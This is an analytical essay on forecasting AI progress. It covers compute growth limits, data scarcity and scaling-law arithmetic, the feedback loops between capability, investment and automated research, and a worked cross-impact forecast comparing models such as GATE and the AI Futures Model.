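Compute spending at the leading labs is still growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, so these labs cannot outgrow the chip supply indefinitely.

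Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Investors may prefer to expand in stages and wait for returns before funding the next stage. Local opposition can also stop projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments could also impose legal limits. Barnett discusses proposals to monitor or ban training runs above a certain size, and caps on the total operations or hardware available to a developer.

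Training runs may also stop getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects runs to reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, around 2027.

These causes would affect research differently:

| Cause | Training compute | Research compute | Hiring of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors hold back | Slows | Slows | Slows |
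| Chips, power or data centres run short | Slows | Slows | Can continue |
| Training runs reach their maximum length | Slows | Can continue | Can continue |
| Law limits the size of a training run | Slows | Slows for the largest experiments | Can continue |
| Law limits a developer's total compute | Slows | Slows | Can continue |

A fully proportional slowdown in algorithmic progress is most plausible when investors hold back funding, because growth in every input to research then slows at once. If training runs only stop getting longer, a forecaster has little reason to project slower algorithmic progress, and labs might even use the freed chips for more experiments.

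## How data supply limits or extends the gains from compute

A lab that gets more compute also needs more data to make good use of it. Forecasters often assume that the lab will find the data. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model makes this assumption, and its later model, *GATE* (2025), leaves out the availability and quality of data. If data run short, extra compute yields smaller gains than these models imply.

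### Ten times the compute, with and without new data

The Chinchilla scaling law adds a term for model size and a term for data to an unavoidable error, E. Because training compute C is about 6ND, a lab with D tokens can afford a model with C/(6D) parameters, and the formula becomes

L = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^β

More compute allows a larger model, which shrinks the model-size term in the loss formula but leaves the data term, B/D^β, unchanged. With D fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however much compute the lab uses. Although the formula adds the effects of model size and data, the effect of compute is non-additive, meaning that it depends on how much data the lab has.

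*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) provides better values for a numerical example than the original study does. It reconstructs 240 of that study's training runs from a chart and obtains E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. This fit implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla's developers used, while the original study's published values imply about 70.

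With the new values, the best use of 10^26 FLOP is a model of about 1.0 trillion parameters trained on 16.4 trillion tokens. The table shows what happens as compute grows, first with as much new text as the lab wants and then with the same 16.4 trillion tokens:

| Compute (FLOP) | Best dataset if text is plentiful | Avoidable loss with that dataset | Avoidable loss with 16.4 trillion tokens | Compute needed to match the fixed-data run if text is plentiful |
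|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 0.063 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 50 trillion | 0.042 | 0.045 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 10^28 | 155 trillion | 0.028 | 0.037 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 10^29 | 476 trillion | 0.018 | 0.033 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.031 | 5.6 × 10^27 |

Ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by 34% with enough new text and by 28% without it, so the shortage matters little at first. But if the data stays fixed, even unlimited compute cuts the loss only as much as 56 times the starting compute would with enough new text.

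The value of extra text likewise depends on compute. Increasing the supply from 16 to 50 trillion tokens doesn't help at 10^26 FLOP, because a lab could process all of them only by making its model too small. The same increase lowers the avoidable loss by 8% at 10^27 FLOP and by 19% at 10^28.

A data shortage therefore reduces the gains from compute more when compute grows quickly. If compute doubles every year for five years, it rises 32-fold, but with fixed data this is equivalent to only a 12-fold rise with plentiful data, a loss of 0.42 OOM. If compute quadruples every year, it rises 1,024-fold, but this is equivalent to only a 34-fold rise, a loss of 1.48 OOMs. Slowing compute growth from 4× to 2× a year would reduce the five-year gain by 1.5 OOMs with plentiful text but by only 0.45 OOM with fixed text, before counting any effect on algorithms.

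Limited data may raise the loss of very large models more than the table suggests. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found, in two large sets of training runs, that increasing model size and data together lowers loss more than the Chinchilla formula predicts. They raise the sum of the formula's two avoidable loss terms to a power k, which makes the value of data depend on model size. This cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on the largest of their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the largest runs in an older set. An error of 5% would exceed the whole avoidable loss in the table, so the table's overall pattern is more reliable than its exact figures. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also found that β in the Chinchilla data varies with model size, from about 0.3 to 0.6.

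### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the stock of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

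They then estimated from filtering experiments that labs would keep 10% to 40% of the text, and multiplied the remainder by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Taking the middle of each range on a log scale gives about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, puts this "effective stock" at 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes repeated passes over about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, so a forecaster who multiplies it by a further gain from repetition counts that gain twice.

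For demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One extended the historical growth of datasets, 2.4× a year. The other calculated the best dataset for the compute they expected labs to have, at 20 tokens per parameter:

D = √(20C/6)

In the median case, demand for training text meets supply in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. If labs train smaller models on more text than is optimal, to make them cheaper to run, the date comes about a year earlier.

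Later reports have not moved these dates much. In 2025 Epoch AI put the stock at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens and thought training runs could use all of it before 2030. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites 2026 to 2032, and notes that some leading researchers say the pool of good text has already run out. Outsiders can't check this for the frontier labs, which no longer disclose the size of their datasets. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), training sets typically hold between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, the web archive that most of them draw on, probably holds more than 100 trillion.

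The date when training data runs out depends partly on how fast compute grows. By the formula above, a training run of 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens. Under the trends described earlier, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If training compute then grows 4× a year, it reaches the limit in 2.3 years; at 2× a year, it takes 4.6. A lab that improves its models mainly through better algorithms could take longer to reach the limit, since the best dataset size for a run of 10^26 FLOP is only about 16 trillion tokens.

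New sources of human text would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding closed social platforms and private messages could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using private messages would also gravely violate people's privacy. Ten million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The share of web text written by people is also falling. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

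### Getting more from the same text

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for the value of repeated passes over the same data:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Each additional pass over the same text adds less than the one before, and the constant R* sets how quickly the benefit declines. Villalobos and colleagues took from earlier work on repeated data a range for the maximum gain, in which repetition is worth at most 3 to 15 times as much data. At the top of that range, R* is 14, so four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and sixteen passes are worth one pass over about ten times as much.

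In this formula, repeating data never raises the loss, but in practice it can. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, the loss rose when they used too many passes or too many parameters, because the models memorised the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

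The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength, larger models kept improving. Kim and colleagues then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss this approach could reach with unlimited compute, a figure extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best combination they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss that the ordinary recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match.

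Getting data this way takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the recipe suggests, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens. A lab that has only just run out of text won't have that much extra compute, so it could not get the whole gain at once.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm directly. In the simplest version of their formula, repeated tokens count as new ones, but the loss also rises by

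P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. A more flexible version fitted better, with each extra pass doing more damage than the one before. Raising weight decay tenfold cut P by about 70%.

They tested the formulas by training the model that each predicted to be optimal. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the optimum under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula was 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, and the trained model reached a perplexity of 19.3. Under the new formula it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached 17.7. Beyond a certain point, a lab short of text should therefore spend extra compute on a larger model and make fewer passes.

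Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that scarce text hurts large models more than small ones, even after they tuned weight decay and the number of passes over the data for each model. They also found that hiding random words in part of the training input helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. These experiments all used at most 6 billion distinct tokens, while the filtered web has about 100 trillion. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that their gains persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

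Filtering makes each token more useful but leaves fewer tokens. Keeping 10% of a 510-trillion-token web leaves enough for a compute-optimal run of about 10^27 FLOP, while keeping 40% leaves enough for nearly 2 × 10^28. The best filtering level therefore depends on the compute available, which fits the evidence that strict filtering can help small runs and harm large ones. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3, an open model whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and selecting good text, as evidence that quality can replace quantity. The replacement was only partial, since Olmo 3 scored 78% on a mathematics competition where Grok 4, a far larger model, scored 93%.

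### Turning compute into data

A lab can also use its models to write new training data. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter of the model that writes it, and training on it takes about six for each parameter of the model that learns. If the lab keeps only a share p of what it generates, each usable token costs

6N + 2M/p

where N is the size of the model in training and M is the size of the one writing. If the two are equally large and the lab keeps everything, generated text costs a third more compute than human text. If it keeps one token in ten, the cost is more than four times as high. Checking the output costs extra.

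AI models already write so much text that quantity is not the main obstacle to training on it. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is less obvious that a model can learn anything from text that a similar model wrote, but Kim and colleagues found that it can. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens of real text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model did much better than the one that wrote the text, and about as well as they expected from an infinitely large model trained on the original tokens alone. Keeping the real text in the mixture was crucial. When developers repeatedly train models on model output without real text, the output can become more uniform and less realistic.

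Synthetic text has shown weaker results for pretraining at larger scales. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of real text. In some studies, models trained five to ten times faster on a mix of real and synthetic text than on real text alone, but their final performance was no better. This speedup belongs under algorithmic efficiency because it does not raise the best performance that the data allow. Training on synthetic text alone has worked mostly for small models and narrow tasks.

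Compute substitutes for human data much better when a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning on these tasks, the model attempts a problem many times and a checker marks each attempt, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Because the checker supplies information the model did not have, the model can improve on its own earlier output. AlphaZero learned board games this way by playing against itself. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens, on the order of 100,000 times as much.

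Those trillions teach the model to solve certain kinds of problems but add few new facts about the world, so they do not replace trillions of tokens of web text. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that a model can generate only what its earlier training made likely, which would leave some abilities out of reach of this method, but adds that a lab can use more than the base model alone to generate data. When no program can check the work, another model can judge it, but that model's mistakes then become part of the training signal. It is still uncertain how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

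These conditions can differ greatly between kinds of data, as code shows. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 117 training runs on code. Under this fit, a one-billion-parameter model should train on about 125 tokens per parameter, compared with 23 for ordinary text under Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. A lab would therefore run short of human-written code sooner than a text-based estimate suggests. However, code is easy to test, which gives the lab a better way to produce more training data than it has for ordinary text.

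### What to forecast instead of data supply

A forecast can still treat the stock of human text as a separate trend, because a lab's compute has little influence on it. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to grow by 0% to 10% a year. But the amount of data that limits a model also depends on compute and algorithms, which determine how strictly a lab filters, how much it gains from repeating data and how much new data it can make.

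A better quantity to forecast is *effective data*, the number of new human tokens that would train an equally good model:

effective data = filtered human text × gain from repetition + value of generated data

The forecaster should calculate each part of the effective data supply from the compute and algorithms in the same simulated future, then compare the total with the optimal dataset size for the planned run. If the supply is larger, the ordinary scaling law applies without a separate term for data supply. If it is smaller, it replaces the optimal dataset size as D in the formula, and the run gains less from its compute. For example, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would ideally use about 70 trillion tokens, while the central estimate of the effective stock of text is 300 trillion. On these figures, general text does not yet limit the largest runs. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens, the bottom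 of the estimated range, it would limit them within a year if training compute grew 4× annually.

The last term in the formula is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has measured what a generated token is worth across the tasks that matter. A single average would hide the difference between checkable and uncheckable work. Forecasters should therefore estimate effective data separately for each, and assume that using compute to generate data adds much more effective data for checkable work. They should also subtract the compute used for generation from the lab's total, so that they don't count it twice.

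## How capability feeds back into investment and research

Compute, algorithms and data determine how capable AI models are, but the capability of today's models also affects how fast those inputs grow. Two feedback loops are responsible. In the money loop:

1. A lab releases a better model.
2. Customers spend more on it, and investors expect higher profits in future.
3. The lab uses the money to order more chips and data centres.
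4. Once these are running, the lab trains a larger model and runs more experiments.

In the research loop:

1. A lab trains a better model.
2. The model does more of the lab's coding and helps choose its experiments.
3. The lab finds better algorithms sooner.
4. It uses those algorithms to train the next model.

Capability gains can feed back faster through research than through investment, because a lab can run a new algorithm on chips it already has, whereas new data centres take years to build. Investment also strengthens the feedback through research by paying for research compute.

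### Investment chosen within the model

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI and the world economy, represents the money loop in three parts.

The compute part of GATE turns spending into effective compute. Spending on chips adds to a stock that shrinks by about 30% a year as chips fail or become obsolete. Research spending improves algorithms, which makes every existing chip more useful, and chip designs, which help only when new chips are bought. Rapid purchases raise the price per chip because suppliers can't expand quickly, so extra money buys less compute when the feedback loop is running fastest. For example, with an exponent of 3 in GATE's cost formula and its other cost parameter set to one year, buying as many chips in a year as already exist costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and buying twice that many costs 4.3 times the normal price.

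The automation part converts the effective compute of the largest training run into the share of work tasks that AI can do. Extra compute at inference, when the trained model is used, can raise this share somewhat. The share stays at its starting level until effective compute comes within a certain distance, called the FLOP gap, of the amount needed for full automation. It then rises by the same amount with each additional OOM. If the FLOP gap is four OOMs, each OOM lets AI take over a quarter of the tasks it could not do at the start.

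The economic part calculates world output from the work of people, AI and other capital. Its tasks are complements, so the work that only people can do limits the value of additional AI work on other tasks.

An imaginary planner chooses all the investment, dividing output among consumption, chips, chip research, algorithm research and other capital to give households the most valuable consumption over time. Spending therefore responds to the capability the planner expects, even before AI has earned any revenue. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how much compute automation will take.

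Growth accelerates in GATE as AI takes over more tasks, because investment can add AI workers much faster than population growth adds people. Growth slows if the remaining human tasks, chip supply or limits on efficiency become bottlenecks. The FLOP gap has the most influence on how abruptly automation arrives.

The planner is also GATE's main weakness as a forecast of investment. Real labs compete, and may hurry or delay a release in response to rivals. GATE leaves out this competition, along with prices, wages and interest rates. It also omits data and any productivity growth that does not come from AI doing people's work. It represents all algorithmic progress as a single number, so it treats a method that makes existing tasks cheaper the same as one that makes new tasks possible.

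### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

GATE takes the FLOP gap from a 2023 model that Tom Davidson described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Epoch AI also programmed Davidson's model and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* to let readers change its settings. Davidson divided research on chips and algorithms into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI does more of these tasks, which speeds up the research and raises effective compute further.

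Algorithmic progress accelerates in a model of this kind if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the research equation from the discussion of compute slowdowns, this means λ times the growth of effort must exceed β times the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The time between 20% and 100% automation depends heavily on the gap between the compute needed for each. At 1.38 OOMs a year, a gap of four OOMs takes 2.9 years to cross. If automated research raises the average to 2 OOMs a year, it takes two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

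Davidson's model, with its original settings, projected human-level AI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that updating the model for the faster growth of compute and algorithms since then moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about a decade came from inputs growing faster than expected, with no change to the feedback loop. The *AI Futures Model* also gives 2034 for GATE with median settings.

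The AI Futures Model concentrates on the research loop. AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Finally it improves itself without human researchers. Research effort equals taste multiplied by the number of experiments a lab can run. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste. If compute stops growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to

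A^(m − β)

where β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if m is greater than β and fades if m is smaller. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose in December 2025, there was a 38% chance that improvements in taste alone would produce an acceleration. The median time from automated coding to superintelligence was five years.

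The speed of the last stage thus depends most on how m compares with β. The starting date depends on how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated this requirement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from task lengths, revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their preferred method extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2× in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20× at full automation. Uplift minus one would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would lead to late 2027.

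The August version also simulates the training run of the leading model. A lab can't benefit from most algorithmic improvements until it has trained a model with them, and adding this delay made the projected takeoff somewhat slower.

### A fixed investment path

Unlike GATE, the AI Futures Model takes compute growth from a series of numbers its developers choose in advance. If AI improves faster than expected in a simulation, the lab finds better algorithms but does not attract money for more chips. The developers correct for this by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead caps the takeoff at two, five or ten years in some simulations because he thinks automated chip research and production would make very long takeoffs unlikely. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it had not updated its compute series since December 2025, although Halstead's expectations for investment had risen.

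A fixed path is reasonable for the next two or three years, since much of the compute for that period will come from data centres already under construction. It also suits a question about a compute cap, because the cap determines the path. For longer forecasts without a cap, the modeller needs a rule for how investment responds to capability.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simpler model than the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. At current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, its median date for automating over 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency increases between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. Rapid growth in this model requires compute to keep growing, but not full automation of coding or superhuman research taste.

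### How strong the research loop is

AI already does a great deal of work inside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models. None of these figures directly measures how much AI speeds up discovery at the labs.

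To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- **Return to research:** the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. They put each at about 3× a year, which gives a return of 1.
- **Response of research to capability:** how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks.
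- **Response of capability to algorithms:** 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase.

The loop sustains an acceleration by itself if the product exceeds 1. With these values, that would require each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If their productivity gain was zero at the start of that period, it grew by about 9% per point, and the product was 0.56.

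Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. They call the middle quantity the hardest to measure. Their conclusion also depends on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, for which they used a 2024 estimate of pretraining progress. The following table repeats their calculation with the higher rates discussed earlier and with a smaller productivity gain:

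| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Strength if AI doubles productivity | Strength if AI quadruples productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6× | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated gains of 1.4× to 2×, and faster coding raises total research output by less because experiments still need compute. However, the calculation averages over more than a year in which AI's contribution was rising. Research effort may also have grown faster than 3× recently, which would lower the return. The available data therefore make a strength below 1 more likely but don't rule out a higher one.

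A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress considerably while other inputs grow. At 0.5, it eventually doubles the algorithmic growth those inputs would produce alone. This helps reconcile the September calculation with more dramatic estimates from November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasters now think an AI able to replace all of a lab's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

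If Tadepalli is right, much of that acceleration comes from extra research compute instead. That part is part of the money loop and would fade if investment stopped.

The research loop may also run in spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper makes training 1.8 times cheaper, and no further improvement to it can take the total gain beyond 2×. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, where a program can easily check the result. AI research would speed up, but customers might see little improvement in the work they pay for, so the faster research might not bring in more money.

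### How strong the money loop is

Revenue has risen quickly with capability. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1× a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of around 3×. Anthropic's revenue grew about 10× a year for several years.

The AI Futures Project also found that the leading developer's revenue rose tenfold for every 15 ECI points. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, so it would also raise revenue tenfold. If the developer's spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue and chip prices stay the same, the money loop has a strength of 1, even without algorithmic progress.

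That figure is probably too high. Some of a leading company's revenue growth comes from customers it has won from competitors, and some of the growth would have happened anyway as more people learned to use AI. If industry-wide revenue grows 3× in a year while the index rises 15 points, the strength is 0.48.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research loop, partly because the money loop is slower. Loop strengths add, so their 0.56 for the research loop and the 0.48 for the money loop give 1.04, just enough for an acceleration that neither loop could sustain alone. With a twofold productivity gain, the total is 0.76, which is too little. Neither total includes rising chip prices, which would weaken the money loop, or the extra research compute that revenue buys, which would strengthen the research loop. The exact totals are therefore very uncertain, but a forecaster who tests each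 loop separately could miss an acceleration that depends on both.

Revenue cannot keep growing 4.1× a year for long, because it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The feedback from revenue to investment has to weaken before then.

For now, outside investment pays for more of the labs' spending than revenue does. This speeds up the feedback loop, because investors can fund a data centre years before customers pay for it. It also makes compute depend on what investors believe about future capability.

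### Whether cheaper capability raises spending

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

The effect on total spending depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. After a 13-fold fall in price:

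| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 3.6-fold | Falls by 72% |
| 1 | Rises 13-fold | None |
| 1.5 | Rises 47-fold | Rises 3.6-fold |

If customers had kept buying the same level of capability, a threefold rise in revenue alongside a 13-fold fall in price would mean that use had grown 39-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. But many customers have switched to more capable models, and others are new. The calculation attributes all the growth in demand to lower prices, so the true elasticity is probably lower.

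GATE assumes that tasks are complements, so when AI gets cheaper at tasks it already does, those tasks take up a smaller share of total spending, because people need only so much of them. AI's share grows when it becomes able to do new tasks. So far, prices have fallen as AI has gained new capabilities, and total spending has risen. If prices kept falling while capability stopped improving, demand for existing uses might not grow enough to keep spending from falling. A lab that failed to improve its models would also face competitors selling the same capability for a thirteenth of the price within a year.

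### When capability disappoints

The feedback between capability and investment can also run in reverse. A disappointing model earns less and makes investors doubtful. The lab then orders fewer chips, trains a smaller successor and runs fewer experiments, which makes another disappointment more likely.

A small calculation shows how far the damage could spread. Use the earlier formula for algorithmic progress, ga = 0.48 + 0.5 × gc, where gc is the growth of compute. Investors expect effective compute to grow by 1.38 OOMs a year. If it falls short, they reduce the next year's compute growth by r times the shortfall. Each OOM of lost compute growth takes 1.5 OOMs from effective compute, so every shortfall is 1.5r times the previous one. The table starts with one year in which growth is 0.30 OOM too low because an algorithmic advance fails to appear:

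| Year | Shortfall with fixed investment | Shortfall with r = 0.4 | Shortfall with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.69 | 2.23 |

With fixed investment, one bad year leaves effective compute at half its expected level. If investment responds to capability and r is 0.8, effective compute is 170 times below its expected level after five years. The yearly shortfalls die out if r is below two-thirds and grow if it is above.

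The formula gives good and bad news equal and opposite effects. In practice, chip production limits how much investment can speed up compute growth, and existing chips slow any fall in compute. Even if labs stopped buying chips, GATE's depreciation rate implies that their compute would shrink by only about 0.15 OOM a year. Construction times would also spread the changes over more years than the table shows.

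GATE has an option for uncertain investors, but it captures only part of how AI progress affects investment. The planner considers several possible automation curves, one that reaches 100% of tasks and others that level off earlier. Suppose the planner considers final levels of 30%, 60% and 100% equally likely. Once AI passes 30%, the probability of full automation rises from one third to one half, and after 60% it rises to 1. Fear of a plateau can reduce investment at the start, but the true curve in GATE always reaches full automation. The planner's confidence can therefore only grow, and GATE never simulates a drop in investment caused by an actual plateau.

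### Forecasts that change investment

Sarma and colleagues observe that compute-centric forecasting models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. A forecast of rapid progress may therefore help bring that progress about.

Suppose effective compute would grow by 1.10 OOMs a year if nobody published a forecast, and each OOM of forecast growth attracts enough investment to add 0.2 OOM. A forecast of 1.00 then leads to growth of 1.30, and a forecast of 1.50 leads to growth of 1.40. Only a forecast of 1.375 comes exactly true. Its accuracy would not show that growth would have been the same without it. The size of this effect is hard to measure, because investors also see the evidence that the forecasters used.

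A forecast can also become less accurate because people act on it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. They aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. If governments or labs respond to such a warning by slowing down, the forecast may turn out wrong.

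Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Because the forecast is conditional, a deliberate slowdown would not refute it, but there would be no outcome to score it against. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because these can show decision-makers how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. To account for the feedback between capability and investment, a forecaster could publish separate results for high and low investment and say how likely each is. Readers could then see how much of the prediction depends on investors believing it.

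### Why loops need time steps

Gordon's cross-impact program evaluates each event only once, so it models feedback poorly. Suppose the matrix contains "capability disappoints" and "investment slows". Whichever event the program evaluates first can affect the other but cannot be affected by it. If a disappointment slows investment, the slower investment therefore cannot cause another disappointment.

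If the earlier calculation stopped after one round of feedback, the total shortfall would be 0.48 OOM with r at 0.4 and 0.66 OOM with r at 0.8. The full five-year totals are 0.69 and 2.23 OOM. Stopping after one round therefore hides most of the difference between a loop that fades and one that grows.

An analyst can fix the matrix by copying each event for every year and having the program process the years in order. Two events over five years become ten events, and experts must then judge up to 40 effects of earlier events on later ones. The equations above describe the same loop with two coefficients, r for investors and 0.5 for the effect of compute on algorithms.

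A model that moves forward in time, as in system dynamics, makes delays explicit. At each step it can calculate capability, update revenue and expectations, record new chip orders, and add the chips ordered two or three years earlier. GATE has similar update rules for its compute stock, chips and algorithms, but its planner considers the whole future path before choosing how much to invest today. A simpler forecast can have investors react to last year's results instead.

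Modeling the loop in time steps does not make up for the missing evidence about r, and any error in r builds up with every step. The forecaster should therefore draw r for each simulated future from a range that includes values on both sides of the point where the loop changes from fading to growing. The model also needs explicit limits on chip supply and world output, or simulations with a strong loop will soon project more investment than the economy can provide.

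## A worked cross-impact forecast and how to test it

A forecast with three linked events is small enough to work out by hand, and it shows which results depend on the links. This one covers the growth of effective compute over five years. At the start, compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 6×. All the probabilities are illustrative:

- Investment in AI stalls with probability 0.30.
- Compute growth halves in log terms, from 4× to 2× a year, with probability 0.80 if investment stalls and 0.20 if it doesn't.
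- Algorithmic growth halves in log terms, from 6× to about 2.4× a year, with probability 0.50 if compute slows and 0.15 if it doesn't.

Influence runs only from investment to compute to algorithms, so the model is a small Bayesian network and needs no simulation. The overall probability that compute slows is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38. The overall probability that algorithms slow is 0.38 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.15 = 0.283.

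A second forecaster might accept both overall probabilities but treat the two slowdowns as independent:

| Future | Growth over five years (OOMs) | Probability with links | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 6.90 | 0.527 | 0.445 |
| Only compute slows | 5.40 | 0.190 | 0.272 |
| Only algorithms slow | 4.96 | 0.093 | 0.175 |
| Both slow | 3.45 | 0.190 | 0.108 |
| **Mean** | | **5.78** | **5.78** |

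The links make both extremes more likely. The chance that both inputs slow rises from 11% to 19%, and the chance that neither does rises from 44% to 53%. The standard deviation grows from 1.14 to 1.34 OOMs.

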